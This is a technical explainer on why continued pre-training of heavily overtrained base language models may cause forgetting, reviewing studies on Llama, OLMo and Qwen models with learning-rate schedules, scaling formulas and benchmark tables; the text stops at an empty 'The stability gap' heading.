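# Why continued pre-training of heavily trained base language models tends to degrade their existing abilities

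## What are continued pre-training and a heavily trained model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages. The first and by far the longest is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict general text such as web pages, books and computer code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to follow instructions. Many users need a model for material that the base model handles badly, such as clinical notes, recent events or a language that was rare in its training text. One remedy is continued pre-training, in which developers give the finished base model more training of the same kind on new text.

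Continued pre-training improves a model on the new text but often makes it worse at things it did well before, a loss researchers call forgetting. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer initial pre-training makes this loss worse. Eventually, a base model with better scores ends up behind a shorter-trained one after both are trained further. Developers had been lengthening pre-training for years, so the claim matters to anyone who adapts an open model. The evidence is mixed, and several studies from 2026 found little or no loss when the further training was careful.

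### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, compared with 3.17 for its predecessor, Llama 2. Token counts from different model families are therefore not exactly comparable. For example, 15 trillion Llama 3 tokens of English hold about as much text as 18.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens.

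Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The "7B" in Llama-2-7B stands for 7 billion of them.

At each position in a text the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. With only two tokens to predict:

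> The correct tokens got probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, so the losses are 0.693 and 2.079, with a mean of 1.386.
> Perplexity is e^1.386 = 4, the same as for a model that always spreads its probability evenly over four tokens.

Lower is better for both measures. Differences that look tiny can matter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported a perplexity of 7.16 for their model Chinchilla on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 7.75 for an older model, Gopher. In loss that is a gap of 0.08. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, the same two models scored 67.6% and 60.0%. (Hoffmann and colleagues trusted the exam more, since Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text and some of the test articles might have been in it.)

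### Gradient steps and the learning rate

Training goes in steps. At each one the software computes the loss on a batch of text and the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in weight space where the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. In practice, optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the step for each weight, but the learning rate still sets the overall step size. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) pre-trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which took about 500,000 steps.

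The learning rate changes during the run. For years the usual choice was a short warm-up followed by cosine decay, in which the rate rises in a straight line to its peak and then falls along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t - T_{\text{warm-up}}}{T - T_{\text{warm-up}}}\right)\right)$$

For Llama-2-7B, the learning rate rose over 2,000 warm-up steps to a peak of 0.0003, then fell to a tenth of that by the end of training. Three quarters of the way through such a run, the rate is still about 23% of its peak, more than double its final value.

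The cosine formula includes the total length *T*, so a developer has to fix *T* before training starts. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives this as the reason large projects have been moving to a schedule with a warm-up, a long stable phase at the peak rate and a late decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the warm-up at 1–5% of the steps and the decay at the last 10–20%. With this schedule, a developer can start the decay at any point in the stable phase, or return to that phase later and continue training.

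*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) shows perplexity on unseen text dropping sharply in the final 20% of a run, once the learning rate begins to fall. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that developers usually end at between zero and 10% of the peak rate. If pre-training then continues at the decayed rate, the model learns slowly, but raising the rate again, which practitioners call re-warming, moves the weights further from where pre-training left them.

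### Three kinds of further training

Continued pre-training trains a model further with the same objective but on different text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adapting a trained model to new domains, languages or time periods without restarting training. This further training usually uses billions of tokens of raw text. Some teams mix in text of the original kind, which is called replay.

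Mid-training is harder to define. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, treat it as a stage between pre-training and the later stages, meant to strengthen abilities such as mathematics, coding and handling long documents. The model's developer normally does it as a planned part of training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, say that mid-training keeps general text in the mixture, whereas continued pre-training typically switches entirely to the new domain. They also concede that in practice both are often just more next-token prediction, differing in how far the data shifts and in the schedule. Replay mixes earlier data back into continued pre-training, which blurs their distinction further, so it is more useful to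 distinguish the two by whether the first training had already finished.

Fine-tuning is shorter and narrower than continued pre-training. It trains the model on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as instructions paired with good answers, to produce a usable assistant or a specialist at one task. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), a mid-training phase used 50 billion tokens, while each fine-tuning run on the small models used at most 10 million.

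These differences affect how well results from one kind of training apply to the other. Springer and colleagues tested their hypothesis with fine-tuning and with random noise added to the weights. Continued pre-training takes many more steps than fine-tuning, often at a higher learning rate, but its text is much more like the original training data. It is therefore not obvious in advance which should do more damage.

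### How much training is heavy?

Researchers measure how heavily a model has been trained by dividing its training tokens by its parameters, because ten billion tokens is a lot of training for a tiny network but almost none for a huge one. The reference ratio comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models to find the best way to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text. They found that network size and the amount of text should grow together. A model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion should get 205.1 billion, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter.

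The ratio stays near 20 because of the shape of the loss curve. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the final loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens and *E* the part of the loss that no model can remove. Training costs about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. If the two exponents are equal, minimizing the loss at a fixed cost gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), and the size of the budget drops out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supplies values that reproduce the rule: with *B* at 2.85 times *A* and an exponent of 0.35, the ratio comes to 20.

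A heavily trained model is one trained on far more than the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, about 13 times the recommended amount, while Meta reports 2 trillion, or about 14 times. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 1,875 per parameter, or 94 times the recommended ratio.

Later open models were trained even more heavily. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Watts and colleagues worked with OLMo-2-1B, also from 2025, after it had been trained on 4 trillion tokens. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili that was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. The most extreme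 case here is Qwen2-0.5B, a slightly older model from 2024, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 286 | 14 | Touvron and colleagues |
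| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | about 1,470 | 74 | *Index SLM Technical Report* |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 | van Duijn and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 3,700 | 187 | van Duijn and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | about 4,000 | 200 | Watts and colleagues |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | about 24,000 | 1,200 | *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* |

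Developers exceed the 20-to-1 ratio deliberately. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Generating one token takes about 2*N* operations, so a smaller model needs less compute for as long as people use it.

With the coefficients that van Duijn and colleagues list (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the loss formula predicts a loss of about 1.95 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 60 billion parameters to match that loss. The smaller model takes roughly 1.7 times as much compute to train but 7.5 times less to run, so it uses less compute overall after about 2.8 trillion tokens of use. Only the rough size of these numbers is meaningful, because they extrapolate well beyond the runs used to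 fit the formula, none of which went past about 500 billion tokens.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Many systems now generate several answers to a question, and a small model can make more attempts for the same money. The researchers fitted scaling formulas to 106 small models and included the cost of these repeated attempts. The best use of a budget then shifted to much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

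### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of over-training often slide between three statements:

1. Further training costs a model some of its old ability.
2. That cost grows with the length of the first training.
3. The cost can grow so much that the longer-trained model ends up worse than a shorter-trained one.

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network trained on one task and then on another can abruptly lose its ability to do the first, a problem they named catastrophic forgetting. Both tasks use the same weights, and Hou and colleagues explain that updates helping with the new task can disturb the internal representations that supported the old one. Much of the research on continual learning seeks a balance between stability, which preserves old abilities, and plasticity, the capacity to learn new ones.

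After the second stage, Watts and colleagues compute the loss on the original kind of text again, along with the loss on the new data. One further-trained model is weak evidence, because a learning rate too small to teach the model anything would also prevent forgetting. To measure the learning–forgetting trade-off, they repeat the second stage with many settings and look for the least forgetting at each level of success on the new data.

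A model pre-trained for longer can forget more during further training and still end up better. In an invented example, a shorter-trained model has a loss of 2.60 on general text, and further training raises it to 2.70. A longer-trained model starts at 2.50 and rises to 2.65. The longer-trained model has forgotten more, 0.15 against 0.10, but its final loss is still lower. If its loss had risen to 2.75, the extra pre-training would have made the final model worse. Springer and colleagues call that outcome catastrophic overtraining, and they call the amount of pre-training at which it begins the inflection point. Their best-known example is OLMo-1B, which after instruction tuning did over 2% worse on several benchmarks when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion.

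Roberts and colleagues reached an intermediate conclusion. They found that heavily trained models were harder to fine-tune, but that heavy training was still the best use of the budget once fine-tuning was taken into account. However, they compared a small, long-trained model with a larger, shorter-trained one. This comparison helps a developer decide how to spend money, but it doesn't show whether the small model would have done better with less pre-training.

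To show that forgetting grows with the length of the first training, an experiment has to apply the same second stage to models that differ only in that length. Saved copies from a single pre-training run with a cosine schedule also differ in learning rate, because the earlier copies were saved while the rate was still high. Learning-rate decay may also contribute to the damage, so comparing these copies cannot separate the two causes. The OLMo-1B result has this weakness, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. For their controlled experiments, they trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero every time. For a 30-million-parameter model, that range is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. The top of the range is about the same ratio as OLMo-2-1B's, though the model is about a thirtieth of the size.

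A schedule with a stable phase takes less compute, since a developer can branch off at several points and decay the learning rate in the same way on each branch. "The same second stage" can mean either using one learning rate for all models or tuning the rate for each. Using one rate measures how the models respond to similar treatment, while tuning it measures the best that each can do, and the two can give different results.

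Comparisons between released model generations don't isolate the effect of the token budget. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, for example, Meta changed the tokenizer, the training text and the number of parameters along with the token budget.

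## What happened when successive generations of models were trained further?

Several teams have published scores for released models before and after further training, and some did so for successive Llama generations. If longer pre-training makes a model more fragile, later generations should lose more. The published scores show no such pattern, but the comparisons rarely held other factors constant.

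### Astronomy papers and three Llama models

*AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared three Llama models with versions trained further on astronomy texts. The test used 4,425 four-option multiple-choice questions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated from 885 review articles. The researchers judged the questions to be about as hard as a general exam in an astrophysics PhD programme.

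The new text was the abstract, introduction and conclusion of every astrophysics paper on the preprint server arXiv up to July 2023. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-70B on it for a single pass. For Llama-2-7B, they used a version that an earlier project had trained on the same text. To test a base model, they gave it two solved examples and then a question, and took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability.

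Llama-2-7B's score fell from 51.3% to 44.3% after further training. Llama-3-8B stayed level, at 72.0% before and 71.9% after, and Llama-2-70B rose from 73.9% to 76.0%. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the 7B model's fall is far too large to be chance. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on better text, which two small language models produced by summarizing whole papers. That version scored 72.3%, still level with the original.

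Llama-2-7B became worse at answering astronomy questions after further training on astronomy text. It may have lost facts or some of its skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 62.6% on the same next-letter test, 11 points above the base model. Chat training probably added little astronomy knowledge, so the base model must have contained more than its score reflected. A loss of answering skill alone could easily cause a 7-point fall.

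### The chat versions

Pan and colleagues then turned their models into chat assistants and tested them in conversation, where a model had to explain its reasoning and give its answer in a fixed format. All three did worse than Meta's chat versions of the same models:

| Model and new text | Base model, next letter | Chat version, next letter | Chat version, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, extracts | 51.3 → 44.3 | 62.6 → 47.2 | 50.3 → 41.4 |
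| Llama-3-8B, extracts | 72.0 → 71.9 | 73.6 → 68.4 | 72.9 → 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries | 72.0 → 72.3 | 73.6 → 70.9 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, extracts | 73.9 → 76.0 | 71.4 → 75.4 | 70.7 → 64.7 |

In conversation, Llama-3-8B lost 11.1 points and Llama-2-7B lost 8.9, so the newer, longer-trained model appears to have degraded more. Some of the difference may come from chat training rather than the astronomy text, because the models in each pair differ in both. Pan and colleagues used about 30,000 conversations, only a third of them about astronomy, while Meta's chat training was far more extensive. They did not report a version of the original Llama-3-8B trained on the same conversations, which would have made the comparison fair.

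The 70B results suggest that the chat data caused much of the harm. The astronomy chat model still had the knowledge, since it beat Meta's chat model by 4 points on the next-letter test, but it scored 6 points lower than Meta's in conversation. Pan and colleagues concluded that their chat data was inadequate.

The chat training can't be the whole explanation, though. Both astronomy versions of Llama-3-8B had the same chat training, but afterward the one trained on summaries scored 69.0% in conversation and the one trained on extracts scored 61.8%. Before chat training, their scores were within half a percentage point of each other. Training on extracts must have done some damage that the base-model test didn't detect.

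### What AstroSage changed

An overlapping team tried again with Llama-3.1-8B, an update of Llama-3-8B with the same number of parameters and about the same amount of pre-training. de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, changed almost everything else:

- The new text contained about 250,000 complete papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks. It came to 3.3 billion tokens, which the model read twice.
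- The peak learning rate was 0.00015, against 0.00002 in the earlier work.
- The chat data included 8.8 million question-and-answer pairs generated from the papers.
- The final model, AstroSage-8B, was a weighted average of the team's weights (75%) and those of Meta's chat model (25%), a technique called merging.

AstroSage-8B scored 80.9% on the 4,425 questions, compared with 72.9% for the Llama model it came from. The team had excluded the review articles behind the questions from the training text. So two models of the same size, with similar pre-training, scored 11 points below and 8 points above the models they started from. That 19-point difference came from how the teams trained them further, and it is larger than any difference between generations in the table above.

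Before merging, the model trained with the new recipe did worse than Meta's chat model on five of six general benchmarks. Merging recovered much of the loss, though not in following instructions. To test whether merging had also added astronomical knowledge, de Haan and colleagues trained the unmerged model on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the astronomy test's answer format. Its astronomy score then nearly matched the merged model's. Merging had therefore restored the ability to answer questions in that format, which makes it more plausible that Llama-2-7B had lost the same kind of skill.

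De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version in *AstroMLab 4*. They added general web text to the astronomy data, used new chat data with worked reasoning, and merged again. They also removed unanswerable questions from the test, leaving 3,846. On this set, the 70B model rose from 82.5% to 89.0% and the 8B model from 75.7% to 81.9%. The gains were almost equal, although the smaller Llama had seen about nine times as many tokens per parameter in its initial training. The researchers caution that a high astronomy score does not necessarily mean good general ability.

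### Web pages newer than the model

In a more systematic study, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six base models from three families on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training text ends. They used either 6 billion tokens of the best pages or 40 billion of a broader selection. They then tested the models on news from before and after the cutoff and on thirteen general tests.

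Average accuracy on the general tests stayed within one percentage point of the base model for all six models, but scores on individual tests rose or fell by more. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, OLMo-2-1B fell from 57% to 50% and OLMo-2-7B from 64% to 58%. OLMo-2-1B's average still rose by a point, partly because it gained 10 points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions. Öncel and colleagues describe CommonsenseQA as the only test on which any model lost more than two points, but their full results also show OLMo-2-7B falling from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic. Gemma-3-1B's results are not very informative, because several of its scores started close to chance and could not fall much.

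Five of the six models improved on news from before the cutoff. After further training, OLMo-2-7B, for example, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the older true-or-false questions, but from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across all the settings they tried, Öncel and colleagues found that a model lost about six correct answers for every ten it gained. Some of these changes probably came from guessing, since most of the models were not far above chance on these questions.

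Two features of the experiment made it a mild test. The researchers tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best, which for the OLMo models was 0.000001. At a rate 26 times higher, OLMo-2-1B fell by 10 points on CommonsenseQA, 6 on arithmetic and 3 on MMLU. Also, 60–70% of the web addresses in the new text had appeared in an earlier crawl, so the models were partly training on the kind of text they had started with. Öncel and colleagues reasonably argue that developers would update a model this way in practice, but the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar text, such as hospital notes or a rare language.

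The general averages of three Qwen3 models changed by at most half a point after training without a search for a good learning rate. Llama-3.2-3B's score on older news fell only from 0.536 to 0.535 after three successive updates, each on six months of web pages.

### German medical text

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained four sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They started from the instruction-tuned versions rather than the base models, and afterwards merged each result with its original. They report no catastrophic forgetting, but that conclusion is about the merged models. The scores from before merging are less reassuring, especially in mathematics:

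| Model | Maths: original | Maths: before merging | Maths: after merging | Average: original | Average: before merging | Average: after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
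| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |

The maths column shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the average covers GSM8K and four other general tests. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-3B because the published average for the original model doesn't match its five scores. Before merging, maths scores fell in six of these seven models, by 13 points in Qwen3-4B. The averages barely moved because other scores rose. In Qwen3-4B, for example, scores rose on science questions, general knowledge and sentence completion.

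All five tests were in German, as was the new text. Better German could therefore have hidden losses in other abilities, and the study has no English scores that would reveal them. Qwen2.5-7B also gained 15 points in maths from training on medical web pages, which are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. The original model could probably already solve many of the problems but gave its answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise.

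### Portuguese and Japanese

Llama-2-7B did badly in astronomy but well in Portuguese. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) selected 10 billion tokens of educational Portuguese text and trained the model on them twice. Its score on a Portuguese benchmark of more than 40 tasks rose from 29.2 to 37.6, with gains in every category. With the same training, TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model previously trained on 1 trillion tokens, improved from 10.1 to 13.7, but its scores in ethics, code and general knowledge stagnated or fell slightly.

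The results for Llama-2-7B were opposite because the model had seen very little Portuguese and so had a lot to gain, whereas it could already answer many astronomy questions. Almeida and colleagues tested only in Portuguese, so they did not measure how much English the models lost.

The Japanese Swallow models, which span several Llama generations, do provide evidence on English. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes how Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were trained further. Average Japanese scores rose by about 7 points, while English scores fell by 2–5 points, less in the larger models. Scores on the English GSM8K maths benchmark fell to about the level of those on its Japanese equivalent.

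The developers then moved on to newer base models. Swallow LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024) lists 8B and 70B models made from Llama 3, again mainly by adding Japanese text. For the next generation, tokyotech-llm's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.1* reports training on about 200 billion tokens and says the model retained its English abilities. According to Swallow LLM, the 8B version has a Japanese average of 49.05, compared with 43.59 for Llama 3.1 itself and 47.17 for the Llama 3 version.

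English performance dropped less with Llama 3.1 than with Llama 2, although Llama 3.1's initial pre-training was more than seven times longer. However, the developers were also improving their methods, which may explain the smaller drop. The Swallow Project (2025) later released another version of the same Llama 3.1 8B model with a refined recipe and reported better performance.

### Do newer, longer-trained generations suffer more?

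The table below sorts the main results by first-stage tokens per parameter. For Qwen, it uses Alibaba's figures of about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

| Base model | First-stage tokens (per parameter) | New text | Method | Score before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 2 trillion (29) | Extracts from astronomy papers | One pass | Astronomy 73.9 → 76.0 | Pan and colleagues |
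| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 trillion (214) | Astronomy plus general web text | 2.5 passes, chat training, merging | Astronomy 82.5 → 89.0 | de Haan and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion (286) | Extracts from astronomy papers | Continued pre-training by an earlier project | Astronomy 51.3 → 44.3 | Pan and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion (286) | Educational Portuguese | Two passes, 20 billion tokens | Portuguese 29.2 → 37.6 | Almeida and colleagues |
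| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion (555) | Recent web pages | Very low learning rate | General 73 → 73, CommonsenseQA 64 → 58 | Öncel and colleagues |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1 trillion (910) | Educational Portuguese | Two passes, 20 billion tokens | Portuguese 10.1 → 13.7 | Almeida and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion (1,875) | Extracts from astronomy papers | One pass | Astronomy 72.0 → 71.9 | Pan and colleagues |
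| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 trillion (1,875) | Astronomy papers and books | Two passes, chat training, merging | Astronomy 72.9 → 80.9 | de Haan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B (instruct) | 18 trillion (about 2,600) | German medical web text | One pass, before merging | General German 58.9 → 62.3 | Doll and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4 trillion (2,740) | Recent web pages | Very low learning rate | General 64 → 65, CommonsenseQA 57 → 50 | Öncel and colleagues |
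| Qwen3-8B (instruct) | 36 trillion (about 4,500) | German medical web text | One pass, before merging | General German 66.1 → 66.5 | Doll and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 trillion (7,260) | Recent web pages | Very low learning rate | General 60 → 60, CommonsenseQA 47 → 47 | Öncel and colleagues |

(The ratio for OLMo-2-1B is lower here than the 4,000 given earlier because Öncel and colleagues count its parameters as 1.48 billion, not 1 billion.)

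The drops in score don't get larger further down the table. The largest drop in astronomy was in an old, relatively lightly trained model. The most heavily trained model, Llama-3.2-1B, kept its general scores, but it also learned almost nothing from the further training, so its stability is weak evidence about how heavy pre-training affects forgetting.

The two Qwen generations are the closest here to a matched comparison, because Doll and colleagues used the same text, learning rate and number of passes for all eight models. Among the smallest models, the average score before merging fell by about half a point in both generations. At the next size up, Qwen2.5 lost a point and Qwen3 held steady. Both gained at the largest size, but Qwen2.5 gained more. On a set of 180 German health conversations, three of the four merged Qwen3 models finished below their originals, and the Qwen2.5 family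 did somewhat better. This result slightly favours the over-training hypothesis, but the test was small and the scores were noisy.

On news questions about events from before the cutoff, the most lightly trained of the six models gained the most (0.06), and the most heavily trained was the only one to decline (by 0.01). This is another hint, but the rank correlation between tokens per parameter and the change in score is about −0.6, which could easily be chance with six models. Öncel and colleagues say they do not claim to have isolated the cause.

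### What else changed between generations

Model size is the hardest confound to remove. Models in a family are often trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller ones have more tokens per parameter. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, for example, were both trained on 2 trillion tokens. When further training makes the 7B model worse and the 70B model better, the cause could be either that the 7B model was trained on more tokens per parameter or that it has less capacity. Öncel and colleagues point out the same problem in their OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2 pairs.

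The original training text changed too. A newer model has usually been trained on more of the web, quite possibly including many of the papers and pages in the "new" text. Training on them again would add little knowledge and do little damage to existing abilities, which may be why Llama-3-8B's performance in astronomy hardly changed. The tokenizer makes a smaller difference. Llama 3 needs about 20% fewer tokens than Llama 2 for the same English papers, so training on them takes fewer steps.

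The second stage varied even more than the first. Peak learning rates ranged from 0.000001 for the OLMo models to 0.001 for Curió-Edu, a thousandfold difference, although the two aren't strictly comparable because Almeida and colleagues used a different optimizer. Even within the astronomy series, Pan and colleagues split the text into pieces of at most 512 tokens for Llama-3-8B and 2,048 for Llama-2-70B.

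Some teams also froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. This choice seems to matter less. An early astronomy version of Llama-2-7B, trained with an adapter on abstracts alone, scored 43.5%, close to the 44.3% of the version trained on longer extracts. Öncel and colleagues likewise found that a model with a large enough adapter learned nearly as much from the new web pages as one whose weights were all trained.

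The choice of test also makes the models harder to compare. Rising Portuguese scores measure learning, falling English scores measure forgetting, and scores on the astronomy questions mix the two. Chat training and merging add further uncertainty because either can hide damage or add to it. These problems don't invalidate the reports' findings about their own models, but they leave at least four possible causes for any difference between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

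## How does the damage depend on the amount and kind of new text?

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what causes forgetting. A cleaner method is to take one base model, train copies of it on different amounts or kinds of new text, and measure what each copy loses. Several teams did this in 2024 and 2025. Their experiments show how much forgetting continued pre-training causes and how strongly it depends on the text and the learning rate. Most held the length of the original pre-training fixed, so they can't show whether longer pre-training makes forgetting worse.

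### How forgetting grows with the amount of new text

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web pages, then trained copies of it on up to 50 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They measured general ability as each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

The average score started at 52.3% and fell gradually as the amount of maths text grew, by a few points at most. A few points is a large loss at this stage, because the gains from pre-training had almost stopped. Models of the same size scored 49.4% after 40 billion tokens of pre-training, 51.9% after 80 billion, 52.3% after 160 billion and 52.5% after 320 billion. A three-point drop would therefore return the model to about the 40-billion-token score, which it would have reached a quarter of the way through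 its original pre-training.

Some copies trained on the same total amount of text, but with 8 billion tokens of the original kind of web page mixed in with the maths. Their general scores stayed higher at every budget. The learning-rate settings were the same with and without this replay, so the difference must come from the text.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the copies on 100,000 maths questions. The copy with 8 billion tokens of replay solved 21.0% of a set of school word problems, compared with 19.3% for the copy trained on maths alone. They concluded that a modest amount of replay helps the new skill too. However, a copy with only 1.6 billion tokens of replay solved 16.2%, three points fewer than the copy with none. Such a small amount of replay is unlikely to have lowered the score that much, so the results probably vary by a few points from run to run.

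Average scores are a coarse measure of forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) points out that they treat all the questions in a benchmark as interchangeable. A model can lose some answers and gain others while its average stays the same, as happened with the news questions in the previous section. The model's loss on the original kind of text is a finer measure.

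### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, used this loss to work out how forgetting depends on model size and the amount of new text. They pre-trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then trained each one on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens and several levels of replay. This was so little text that training repeated it many times. They measured each model at the point where it best predicted unseen text of the new kind, before it began to overfit.

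The following formula predicted the final loss with an average error of about 0.5%:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Both losses are on the original kind of text. *D* is the number of different new tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *p* the share of replay. The other five numbers are constants that Bethune and colleagues estimated separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers, *A* is 1,523, *B* is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and *E* is 0.06. With 30 million tokens of papers, no replay and the largest model:

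> D^β = 30,000,000^0.30 ≈ 175
> N^α = 1,270,000,000^0.74 ≈ 5,460,000
> Rise in loss = 1,523 × 175 / 5,460,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11

That rise increases perplexity on the original kind of text by about 12%. The same calculation for other kinds of text gives these rises in loss, which are approximate because the published constants are rounded:

| 30 million tokens of new text | 41M model, no replay | 41M model, 1% replay | 1.27B model, no replay | 1.27B model, 1% replay |
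|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Computer code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The kind of text strongly affects the damage, especially for the small model, which loses about ten times as much from training on maths exercises as from training on Wikipedia. Bethune and colleagues found that text unlike the original training data caused the most forgetting. They suggest that a small model can only fit the new text by losing some of its existing abilities, while a large one can keep most of them.

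Forgetting grows more slowly than the amount of text. Ten times as much text multiplies the part of the rise that depends on *D* by about 2 for scientific papers, 2.8 for maths exercises and 1.3 for Wikipedia.

Applying the formula to ordinary continued pre-training would be risky. Qi and colleagues used over a thousand times more new text than the largest amount here, and did not need to repeat it as often. The formula also has no term for the length of the first training, because all five models had about the same number of tokens per parameter.

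### The stability gap

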